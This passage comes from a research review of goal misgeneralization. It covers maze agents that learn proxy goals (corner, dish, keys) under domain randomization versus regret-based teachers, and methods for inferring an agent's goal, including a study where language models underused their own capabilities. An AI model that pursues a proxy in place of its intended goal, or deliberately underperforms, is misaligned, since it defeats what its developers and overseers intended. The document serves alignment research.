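Even scores fitted to each agent's choices leave a loss of 0.092. Predicting from training history closes about 78% of the gap between a blind guess's loss and that figure, and using the last stage alone closes about 58%. An earlier goal therefore matters a good deal, while the order of the two stages adds very little on average. The model also generalized to longer training. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage, its loss on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of a blind guess.

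The 79.0% figure is the better measure of how well the model predicts which of two objects an agent prefers. Excluding the "neither" attempts can't change which object the agent reached more often, so the drop from 87.7% presumably comes from pairs where the agent seldom reached either object. Those pairs look like near-ties when the failed attempts are included.

The failed attempts also make it hard to separate skill from goal. The scoring treats "neither" as a third option that the agent can prefer, but an agent that runs out of time may be either lost or uninterested. Each agent's training goal appears in 23 of the 276 pairs, so one could check whether an agent that ignores two unfamiliar objects can still navigate when its own goal is present. Accidental contacts are a smaller problem of the same kind, since the first object the agent touches counts as its choice.

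Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse a preference. Some of what the model fails to predict may therefore be due to chance. The two studies also got different results on colour and shape. Shape generally had more influence than colour in the 2026 experiments, where crosses were the strongest feature and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. Brown and Young attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but the agents in Maze II had convolutional networks too. Whether colour or shape has more influence seems to depend on which colours and shapes the experimenter picks.

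That dependence limits every experiment of this design. Each one measures a preference between cues that the experimenter has named, and "the agent seeks yellow things" looked like a good description of Maze II until it was tested with a green line. Testing 276 pairs makes this kind of misdescription less likely, and the consistent scores allow predictions about untested pairs. But the pairs cover only colour and shape. Brown and Young placed the objects at random, so if an agent also favoured the top right corner or the nearer object, that preference would appear in the scores only as choices closer to 50%.

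## The experiment that tested environment-design agents for their goals

Neither Brown and Young nor Langosco and colleagues used a teacher to choose the levels, so their experiments don't show whether choosing levels by regret changes the goal an agent learns. UED's developers had promoted it as a way to train agents more efficiently and make them more capable on new levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether UED also prevents agents from learning a proxy goal when the levels that would expose the proxy are rare in training.

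The experiment compared domain randomization with two UED methods on three small maze tasks. It measured each trained agent's return and *proxy return*, which is what the agent would have earned if the proxy goal had been rewarded.

### Three tasks with a known proxy

All three tasks take place on a 13 × 13 grid. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall block, so each level has about 42 blocks. A mouse can move up, down, left or right for at most 128 steps. It sees the whole grid, unlike the agents in the standard mazes. Its network receives separate tables of zeros and ones, called channels, that mark the walls, the mouse and each type of object.

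| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests, each of which uses up a key |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as chests |
| Non-distinguishing levels | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing levels | Cheese on a random square | Cheese and dish on separate random squares | 10 keys, 3 chests |
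| What ends an attempt early | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the cheese or the dish | Opening as many chests as the keys allow |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Training runs per setting | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Two of the tasks are closely related to the mazes that Langosco and colleagues used. Cheese on a Dish replaces their choice between colour and shape with a choice between two objects, the cheese and the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the cheese one channel and the dish six identical ones to encourage agents to follow the dish and so produce a clearer case of misgeneralization.

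For each task they wrote one program that generates mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that generates mostly distinguishing ones. Each training level came from the distinguishing generator with probability $\alpha$:

$$\Lambda^{\text{Train}}_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{non-distinguishing}}+\alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{distinguishing}}$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, or from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0 and 1 as baselines.

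The classification is approximate. In the corner task, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels classified as distinguishing, so the mouse can't learn anything from those levels. In Keys and Chests, all the surplus keys might lie on the best route to the chests.

Even a small $\alpha$ can amount to many levels. Under domain randomization, the agent trained on 256 new levels at a time, for 128 steps each, or about 1.56 million levels over 200 million steps. Only about 16 of those would have the cheese away from the corner at $\alpha=0.001\%$, but more than 15,000 would at 1%.

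### The teachers and their regret estimates

Domain randomization trained agents on levels drawn directly from this mixture. Robust prioritized level replay sampled from the same mixture but trained agents only on levels from its buffer, which held the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also made 12 random edits to each level it had just used for training. In the main experiment, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but it couldn't move the cheese out of the corner. ACCEL could therefore make many variations of a distinguishing level it had found, but it couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

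The agents all used the same type of network and learned from the same number of steps. The UED methods also had to test the agent on levels before deciding which levels to keep. Based on the published settings, this roughly tripled the number of simulated steps, and training took about twice as long.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each UED method one of two regret estimates. The *max-latest* estimate is the highest return any version of the agent has achieved on the level during training, minus the current agent's average return there:

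$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

The *oracle-latest* estimate replaces the highest return achieved with the highest return possible:

$$\hat G_{\text{oracle-latest}}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

In the cheese tasks, a program finds the length $d$ of the shortest route, and the best possible return is $0.999^{d-1}$. Keys and Chests requires more computation. With three keys and ten chests, there are 6 orders in which to collect the keys, 720 ways to choose three chests in order, and 5 ways to interleave the keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The program checks all 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 combinations.

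This calculation is rarely possible outside toy problems, so the oracle-latest results show how well UED could work with a much better regret estimate than most developers have. The max-latest results are closer to current practice.

### Three readings for each agent

An agent's low return on distinguishing levels could mean that it pursues the proxy or that it can't navigate. To separate these explanations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured three averages:

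1. The intended return on 256 distinguishing levels.
2. The intended return on 256 non-distinguishing levels, which tests whether the agent learned the basic task.
3. The proxy return on 256 distinguishing levels, which tests whether the agent still has enough skill there to achieve the proxy goal.

Each agent spent 512 steps on each level, enough for at least four attempts. In the corner task, the proxy return counted only the first visit to the corner in each attempt. For Keys and Chests, the researchers found it hard to define a single proxy reward, so they recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. They did not use any of these proxy measures in training.

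| Return on non-distinguishing levels | Intended return on distinguishing levels | Proxy return on distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Skilled, with the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | Skilled, with the proxy goal |
| High | Low | Low | Skill lost on these levels, or a different proxy |
| Low | Low | Low | Never learned the basic task |

Another experiment shows why the non-distinguishing levels are needed. In the corner and key tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents with teachers that minimized the agent's return, an approach that Dennis and colleagues had already criticized. These agents did badly on distinguishing levels, as corner-seekers do, but also on non-distinguishing levels. In the corner task, for most values of $\alpha$, about 80% of the levels in the teacher's buffer had unreachable cheese, compared with about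 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. The researchers suspect that the agents trained mainly on levels where they never earned reward. Measuring only the intended return on distinguishing levels would not have revealed that this was a capability failure.

### Domain randomization followed the proxy

With domain randomization, agents misgeneralized in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Below these thresholds, agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and had high proxy returns on distinguishing ones, so they were still capable but pursued the wrong goal.

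By the earlier count, a mouse trained at $\alpha=1\%$ in the corner task still misgeneralized after encountering more than 15,000 levels with the cheese outside the corner. Theorem 1 had shown only that a nearly optimal policy *could* misgeneralize, but in these tasks ordinary training produced such policies.

The threshold evidently depends on the task, so a percentage that is safe in one environment may not be enough in another. In CoinRun, 2% greatly reduced misgeneralization, though Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares.

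### Regret-based teachers found the rare levels

In the corner task, agents from both UED methods generalized correctly at $\alpha=1\%$ with either regret estimate, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret did best, producing agents that were robust in all three tasks at every positive $\alpha$ tested, including 0.001%. Based on the published settings, ACCEL at 0.001% would have sampled only about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire run of the corner task.

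Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded what share of each teacher's chosen levels were distinguishing. Except for those using max-latest estimates in Keys and Chests, the teachers chose these levels more often than random sampling would have. This fits the theory, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on such levels. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret there falls, so the teacher should choose them less often. The published shares are averages over all of training, so they may understate how common these levels were while the mouse was still ignoring the cheese.

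The share fell as $\alpha$ became smaller, a limit that the idealized theory doesn't have. Robust replay can reuse a level often, but only if it has already sampled it. At $\alpha=0.001\%$, it would sample roughly 30 distinguishing levels in a run of the corner task, enough to fill less than 1% of its buffer. ACCEL could fill much of its buffer with edited copies of just a few distinguishing levels, which helps to explain its advantage.

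Extra computation is unlikely to be the main reason for UED's success, although the UED methods simulated more steps. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps, 7.5 times the usual length. At $\alpha=0.1\%$, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower values, further training helped less and less, and the agents remained less robust than those that most UED methods produced after 200 million steps. This comparison used only three training runs per method in one task, but the difference in computation was large.

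Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that choosing levels by regret can change which goal an agent learns. All the methods used the same networks and the same source of new levels, and agents whose training included distinguishing levels more often generally behaved better on them.

### How a bad regret estimate protects the proxy

The main exception was ACCEL with max-latest estimates, which did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to biased regret estimates. A max-latest estimate can detect that an agent is doing badly on a level only if some version of the agent has done better on it.

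In the corner task, one lucky attempt is enough to estimate regret closely. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse happens to reach the cheese on step 15 in one attempt out of ten and earns nothing in the others. Its best return is 0.986 and its average is 0.099, so its estimated regret is 0.887. If the shortest route takes 12 steps, its exact regret is 0.890.

In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs to get lucky several times in the same attempt. Consider a level with ten keys and three chests where the best route opens the chests on steps 10, 20 and 30, for a return of 2.94. Suppose a mouse that prefers collecting keys opens two chests, on steps 70 and 85, and spends the rest of its time collecting more keys. It earns 1.85, so its exact regret is 1.09. If it does much the same on every attempt, its best return is close to its average, so its estimated regret is close to 0.

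Suppose the same mouse earns 2.9 at best and 2.7 on average on a level with three keys and ten chests. Its estimated regret there is 0.2, so the teacher prioritizes that level, which doesn't discourage the mouse from collecting more keys than it needs. The level that would discourage this drops out of the buffer.

The researchers suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made this problem worse. Robust replay keeps some of the wrong levels, but ACCEL also edits them and may add the variations to its buffer. Domain randomization doesn't have this problem because it doesn't estimate regret, so it keeps including distinguishing levels at the rate $\alpha$ whatever the mouse does.

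The result comes from five training runs per setting in one environment. However, that environment was the most complex of the three, and the failure occurred with the more realistic estimate. A developer therefore can't assume that a UED agent has a more robust goal than an agent trained with domain randomization, even if the UED agent scores better on ordinary mazes.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL was the more flexible teacher but was misled more badly than robust replay. This is a difficulty for an optimistic argument in the paper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that as systems become more capable, they should also become better teachers, able to detect or construct the rare situations that expose a wrong goal. This seems plausible if the teacher's measure of regret improves along with its ability to create levels.

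They propose two ways to improve the estimate. One uses a value network's predictions of future return. The other trains a separate agent to find out how high a return is possible, much as PAIRED does. The separate agent would help only if it had learned to do better than the first. If both agents had learned to collect every key, their returns would be similar and the difference would again be close to 0.

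Ranking levels by learnability may have the same weakness. A level where the mouse never reaches the cheese scores 0, and one where it reaches it by accident in 10% of attempts scores only 0.09. The researchers note that nobody had studied learnability-based teachers for goal misgeneralization. They think such teachers might still help, insofar as they favour distinguishing levels.

### Letting the teacher move the cheese

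ACCEL's success also depended on what its edits could change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions, each making 12 edits per level. Some edits place the cheese again, on a random square with probability $\alpha$ and in the corner otherwise. The last column below gives the approximate chance, calculated from these rules, that an edited copy of a distinguishing corner-task level is also distinguishing when $\alpha=0.1\%$.

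| Version | What happens to the cheese | Copy still distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (the main experiment) | It never moves | 100% |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1-in-12 chance of redrawing its position | 35% |
| Constant | The last edit always redraws its position | 0.1% |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always moves it to a random square | Nearly 100% |

In the binomial version, the chance that no edit redraws the cheese's position is $(11/12)^{12}$, or about 35%. The table does not account for edits that wall off the cheese.

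As the researchers predicted, the identity version generally did better than the constant version, and the binomial version fell in between. This supports the idea that ACCEL works by multiplying the few distinguishing levels it finds. In Keys and Chests with max-latest estimates, however, the binomial version did as badly as the identity version.

The unrestricted version prevented misgeneralization even at $\alpha=0$, when the underlying distribution produced no distinguishing levels, because its edits created many of them. The teacher didn't have to learn that the cheese's position mattered, since the programmers had already included an edit that moved the cheese.

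Standard ACCEL is closer to this version than to the one in the main experiment, because its edits to the standard mazes can move the goal. This is reassuring about proxies based on location, but not about those based on colour.

In a smaller experiment on the corner task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues limited the cheese in distinguishing training levels to a square region around the corner and varied the region's size. They then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization produced low returns for every region size at the values of $\alpha$ they tried, up to 1%. Some UED agents generalized well beyond the region they had trained on. Most settings had only one training run, so this is weak evidence about how large the region needs to be.

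### Making the dish harder to ignore

The dish was a deliberately conspicuous proxy, encoded in six identical channels. To test how much the result depended on this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish task using 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 channels, with three training runs per setting. With one channel, the cheese and the dish were equally easy to detect, and agents from all the training methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat robust even at small values of $\alpha$.

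Adding channels made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on the UED agents. The teachers also chose distinguishing levels at about the same rate regardless of the number of channels. The researchers suggest that a more conspicuous dish affects what the agent learns without preventing the teacher from detecting the agent's high regret.

This makes the 1% threshold for domain randomization in the dish task hard to interpret. The proxy had six times as many channels as the intended goal, and a different number of channels would have given a different threshold. But the experiment also shows that UED helped most when agents were most prone to learn the proxy.

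### Blind spots

An average over 256 levels can hide a fault that affects only certain parts of the maze. To look for such faults in the corner task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the wall layout and starting square the same and placed the cheese on each of 122 other open squares in turn. They tested each agent for 512 steps per cheese position and plotted the average returns as a heatmap.

More advanced methods and higher values of $\alpha$ generally produced agents that could reach the cheese in more places. But some agents had blind spots, cheese positions where they did badly despite doing well elsewhere. An agent with blind spots can have a high average return but not low worst-case regret, so when a UED agent has them, its training hasn't reached the theoretical ideal.

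The heatmaps can't show how common these faults are, because each one tests only the agent from the first of eight training runs, in a single layout. Within each heatmap, only the position of the cheese changes, so a blind spot could mean that the agent ignores cheese in that area or that it can't navigate there. The agent's proxy return at each position would help distinguish between these explanations.

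### What the averages can and can't identify

The three readings are averages over batches of levels, so they don't show which outcomes occurred together. In the corner task, an attempt continues after the mouse visits the corner, so the mouse can reach both the corner and the cheese. If, ignoring discounting, a mouse reaches the cheese in 40% of attempts and the corner in 70%, it could reach both in anywhere from 10% to 40% of attempts.

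| Outcome | With the smallest overlap | With the largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Corner, then cheese | 10% | 40% |
| Corner only | 60% | 30% |
| Cheese only | 30% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 30% |

The same two averages could therefore come from a mouse that never gets lost but often goes to the corner, or from one that gets lost in almost a third of attempts. An experimenter would have to record the outcome of each attempt to tell which.

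The maximum proxy return in the corner task is also lower than the maximum return for the intended goal. According to the published description of the distinguishing generator, the corner is a wall block on 25% of levels. When the corner is open, the mouse can reach it about 82% of the time, judging by the non-distinguishing levels. A perfect corner-seeker would therefore get a proxy return of only about 0.75 × 0.82, or roughly 0.6, while a perfect cheese-seeker could get about 0.9 for the intended goal.

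Neither problem undermines the clearest cases. A mouse going to cheese elsewhere is unlikely to pass through the corner, and a mouse wandering at random is unlikely to reach it quickly. A high proxy return with a low intended return is therefore good evidence that the mouse is heading for the corner. The returns are hardest to interpret near the thresholds, where agents may behave differently across levels or training runs.

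The dish task avoids the overlap because reaching either object ends the attempt. If a mouse reaches the cheese in 40% of attempts and the dish in 50%, it reaches neither in about 10%. It can reach both in one attempt only when they share a square, which happens in fewer than 1% of levels.

The dish task also gives better evidence that the mouse has the skill its intended goal requires. In the corner task with a small $\alpha$, nearly every successful attempt in training ends in the top left corner, so the mouse learns to reach that corner from anywhere but may never learn to reach other squares efficiently. Its proxy return shows only that it can reach the corner, so it isn't certain that every corner-seeking mouse meets Shah and colleagues' condition of being capable of the *intended* goal. In the dish task, the shared position of the cheese and dish varies across the maze, so the mouse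 has to learn to reach any square. It then needs to learn only which object to follow, which may be one reason fewer distinguishing levels were enough.

The proxy interpretation is weaker in Keys and Chests. Ten keys occupy about 8% of the open squares, so even a mouse that navigates poorly will pick some up. Delay also has little effect on the return, which falls only from 2.94 to 2.76 when the mouse opens three chests on steps 70, 85 and 100 instead of 10, 20 and 30. A large loss therefore means that the mouse failed to open some of the chests in time, which could result from either poor navigation or a preference for keys.

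All three tasks test the agents' navigation only lightly, because the test levels have the same kind of random walls as the training levels and the mouse sees the entire grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test their agents on larger mazes or on mazes designed by people, such as Labyrinth. Their capability measurement therefore shows that an agent learned to navigate scattered blocks, but it gives little evidence of how well the agent would navigate an unfamiliar kind of maze. The results also may not carry over to agents with a limited view, for which the theoretical guarantee is weaker. Researchers have tested the navigation of the established benchmark agents in difficult new mazes, but they haven't measured a proxy return there.

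### Replications and later work

A limited search for work published up to October 2026 found no independent replication of this experiment and no follow-up that measured proxy returns in other UED agents. The closest later work it found is by Brown and Young, who compared more than 100 training procedures but didn't include teachers that select levels by regret.

Repeating the experiment would take a modest amount of computing. Each run took between 40 minutes and two hours on a single graphics processor, and the main experiments took about 1,200 processor-hours in total. The open-source package *jaxgmg* provides environments and training programs for studying goal misgeneralization, along with tools for generating mazes and playing the levels by hand. Its developer describes it as unfinished research code, so anyone using it for a replication would need to check it first. More training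 runs in the dish task would be a good start, because its outcomes are the easiest to interpret and its published averages come from only three runs.

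## Inferring an agent's goal from its paths and its network

More runs would make the averages more precise, but the averages would still cover only the goals the experimenter named beforehand. Some researchers have instead tried to infer the goal that best explains an agent's path or the workings of its network. None of them used agents trained by environment design, and some used scripted paths. Several of their calculations would still be feasible in mazes as small as those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

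### Weighing goals against habits

In their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues use a comparison that Orseau, McGill and Legg had proposed in 2018. An *agent*, in this scheme, chooses moves that lead to some goal. A *device* follows a fixed habit, such as going left whenever there is a wall ahead. For a recorded path $\tau$, the experimenter calculates how probable the path is under each explanation:

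$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ is a candidate goal, $d$ is a habit, and $\eta$ is the weight that the experimenter gives each one before looking at the path. On a grid of 20 × 20 squares, the calculation has four steps:

1. List the candidate goals. Every square that the agent can reach counts as one, and all have equal weight.
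2. For each goal, find the probability of the path for an agent that makes the best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random move otherwise. Average this over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, so that nobody has to assume a level of skill.
3. List the habits. Each one assigns a move to each type of square that may lie ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). Find the probability of the path for each habit, again averaging over $\varepsilon$.
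4. Compare the totals. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$.

Suppose a mouse takes 12 steps to the corner and each step is the only best move. The corner goal gives each step a probability of $1-\tfrac34\varepsilon$, because a random move is the right one a quarter of the time. Averaged over $\varepsilon$, the path has a probability of about 0.103. With 400 candidate goals, the corner contributes 0.103/400, or about 0.00026, to the total. If no habit explains the path better than random moves do, the device total is about $(1/4)^{12}$, or 0.00000006. The odds are then more than 4,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

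Langosco and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of path. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
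| Random moves from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method clearly separates directed paths from random ones, but it gives goal misgeneralization and robust behaviour the same probability. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues count a path as goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation is more probable and the reward is low. The experimenter can then find the likely goal by comparing $p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$ across the candidate goals.

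The figure of 0.0674 deserves some caution. Fifty random moves have a probability of $(1/4)^{50}$, whose negative logarithm is 69.3, so both explanations describe this path as almost pure noise and the verdict comes from the small difference between them. (The rounded logarithms give 0.047. A difference of 2.6 instead of 3 would give the published figure, and rounding allows for that.)

The paths also came from scripts, not trained networks, and the scripted capability failure was easy to recognize. A mouse that walks straight into a dead end and stays there would be harder to recognize as a capability failure. The dead end is one of the candidate goals, so the calculation would probably classify the mouse as an agent that had reached its goal. The list of habits also omits the wall following that Jiang and colleagues saw in their best maze agents, because a mouse following a wall on its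 right has to detect what is on its right, and these devices respond only to the square ahead.

Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose. In a small maze, a program can find the best move towards every square. In CoinRun, it would have to do the same for every goal definable over the game's images. They mention training a separate agent on each candidate reward as another way to get the probabilities. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so 400 candidates would take about 12,000 hours.

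### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a continuous score. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better one can predict an agent's moves by assuming that it pursues a goal $U$ than by guessing at random. For a maze it can be written as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_{\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

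where $a_t$ is the move the agent makes in state $s_t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible moves. The policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues $U$ with a reliability set by $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. Taking the maximum over $\beta$ means that a clumsy agent can still get a positive score.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or the right, each half the time. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8 as well, so the average logarithm is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. A random guess gets $\ln0.5=-0.69$, and the difference is a score of 0.19. The same formula gives scores for a second goal, "go left":

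| Behaviour | Score for the cheese | Score for going left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that goes to it would score 0.69 both for seeking cheese and for going left, so MEG also needs levels where these goals require different moves. On those levels, MEG distinguishes a mouse with the wrong goal from one that moves at random.

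A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by −1 when an agent does worse than chance.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 squares in which wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, although the policies were still optimal. More policies do well on an easy task, so success on one is weaker evidence of a goal.

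When the goal is unknown, a second algorithm searches for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. In the CliffWorld test with larger goal regions, the score from this search stayed high because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal covering only those squares predicted its moves better than the real reward did. The search can stop at a utility function that isn't the best one, so the score is only a lower bound.

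The score also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Every deterministic policy has the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the moves it makes, which is the bottle-cap problem again. If the experimenter leaves out a variable that the agent responds to, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the agent has no goal.

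Scores from different levels aren't directly comparable either. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two moves but 16.6 for 12 choices among four moves. The score also averages over the states the agent visits, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to different parts of the maze.

### Comparing a policy with randomly drawn ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would be easier to compute. They imagine drawing policies in three ways: uniformly at random, by picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, or by doing the same with a *sparse* reward function, which pays in only a few states. A policy's score is the ratio between its probabilities under two of these schemes, for example

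$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

With ten states and four moves in each, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. If random reward functions produce a particular policy once in 10,000 draws, they are about 105 times as likely to produce it as a uniform draw from all the policies is.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of examples from each scheme. If the classifier gives a probability $q$ that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is $q/(1-q)$. In 10,000 random environments with ten states each, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often.

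They then applied the idea to the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on maths problems, computing the training loss on either one random token per example or every token, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their internal activations. The classifier still worked on copies trained on a different maths dataset, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens per example between the two kinds. This shows that the density of the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but calling that trace goal-directedness requires a further assumption.

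A low ratio might identify a mouse with no consistent goal, but a high ratio wouldn't show what the mouse's goal is. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are both sparse rewards, so a mouse skilled at reaching either would probably have a high ratio.

### Allowing for what the agent can do

Like MEG, the agents-and-devices comparison gives a clumsy cheese-seeker weaker support than a skilled one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures don't isolate goal-directedness from capability. They compare an agent's performance with what its own measured capabilities would allow:

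$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

$R_\pi$ is the agent's return, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the return from random moves, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same relevant capabilities $c$. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does no better than random moves.

Everitt and colleagues built the measure for language models. In one task, a model has to stack the two tallest of three to five blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. To find the model's capability, they first ask it only to estimate a block's height and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts in which an ideal planner chooses blocks using estimates with those errors. The planner's average is the ceiling in the formula.

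Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 performed below the best they were capable of. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Prompting the models to try harder helped only a little.

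The formula itself would carry over to maze agents. Suppose random moves earn 0.05 on a set of distinguishing levels:

| Mouse | Return its skill would allow | Return it earns | GD for the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled corner-seeker | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

Both mice have low returns, but only the corner-seeker leaves most of its skill unused. The experimenter could also repeat the calculation with the proxy reward, since $R$ doesn't have to be the training reward. If a mouse's skill can't get it a higher return than random moves would, the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined.

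Everitt and colleagues' way of measuring capability is harder to apply to the mouse. They can tell a language model to estimate a height and do nothing else, but nobody can tell the mouse to go to a particular square. The experimenter would have to estimate its skill on levels where all the candidate goals coincide, then assume it has the same skill on other levels. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a short subtask needs less goal-directedness than a long task. A score above 1 would suggest that the skill estimate is too low.

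Their published scores cover only the goal in the prompt. They acknowledge that a model may also have goals from training, such as finishing quickly, which their experiments don't measure. Goal misgeneralization concerns these goals from training, so a maze experimenter would need to score the proxy goal as well.

### What the critic values

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have two parts on top of a shared image-processing network. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* predicts how much reward will follow, and training uses its predictions to improve the actor. Because the critic assigns a value to every situation, it seems like a natural place to look for the agent's goal.

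To check this in CoinRun, they gave the critic 950 images from different points in levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which pixels affected the prediction most. The wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin, although they couldn't rule out that the coin had some influence.

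By itself, this would suggest that the agent was heading for the wall, but the actor kept going once the wall was made permeable. The actor's goal therefore can't be read directly from the critic, even though the two share most of their network.

The critic's outputs are also predictions of reward, not measures of what the agent prefers. In training, reward always came at the end of the level, so a high prediction there was correct whether or not the network had detected the coin. The experiment is good evidence that the critic hadn't learned what the reward depends on, but only indirect evidence about the actor. Judging by the invisible-coin baseline, the actor seems to have responded slightly to coins.

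### Policies that a person can read

Another option is to replace the actor with a policy simple enough to inspect. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) uses a method called SYMPOL to train decision trees as policies, with an average of about 50 nodes. Each branch compares one feature of the observation with a threshold, and the leaf at the end gives the move. The thesis includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization. Such trees are useful for this because if no branch depends on where the goal is, the policy can't be following the goal, however well it scores.

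The tree has to be the policy that the experimenter is testing. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it, but that tree may behave quite differently from the network. Marton compared rewards before and after this kind of conversion and found large losses of 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations. For SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly, the difference was close to 0.

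The small trees were competitive in MiniGrid, the package behind the standard mazes. In the larger of two tasks called LavaGap, SYMPOL averaged a reward of 0.953, compared with 0.760 for a neural network. Each average comes from five training runs with five attempts per run. But Marton notes that tree-based models struggle with complex inputs such as images, so the method wouldn't apply directly to agents that see CoinRun or the race tracks as pixels. It also doesn't explain an existing neural agent, because it trains a new agent instead.

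### Maps decoded from a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with an analysis of the network. The language model GPT-OSS-20B was shown the whole grid of a MiniGrid maze as text and asked to move to the goal one step at a time. The model was given its goal in the prompt rather than learning it from reward in the maze, but the study covers several problems that arise with maze agents.

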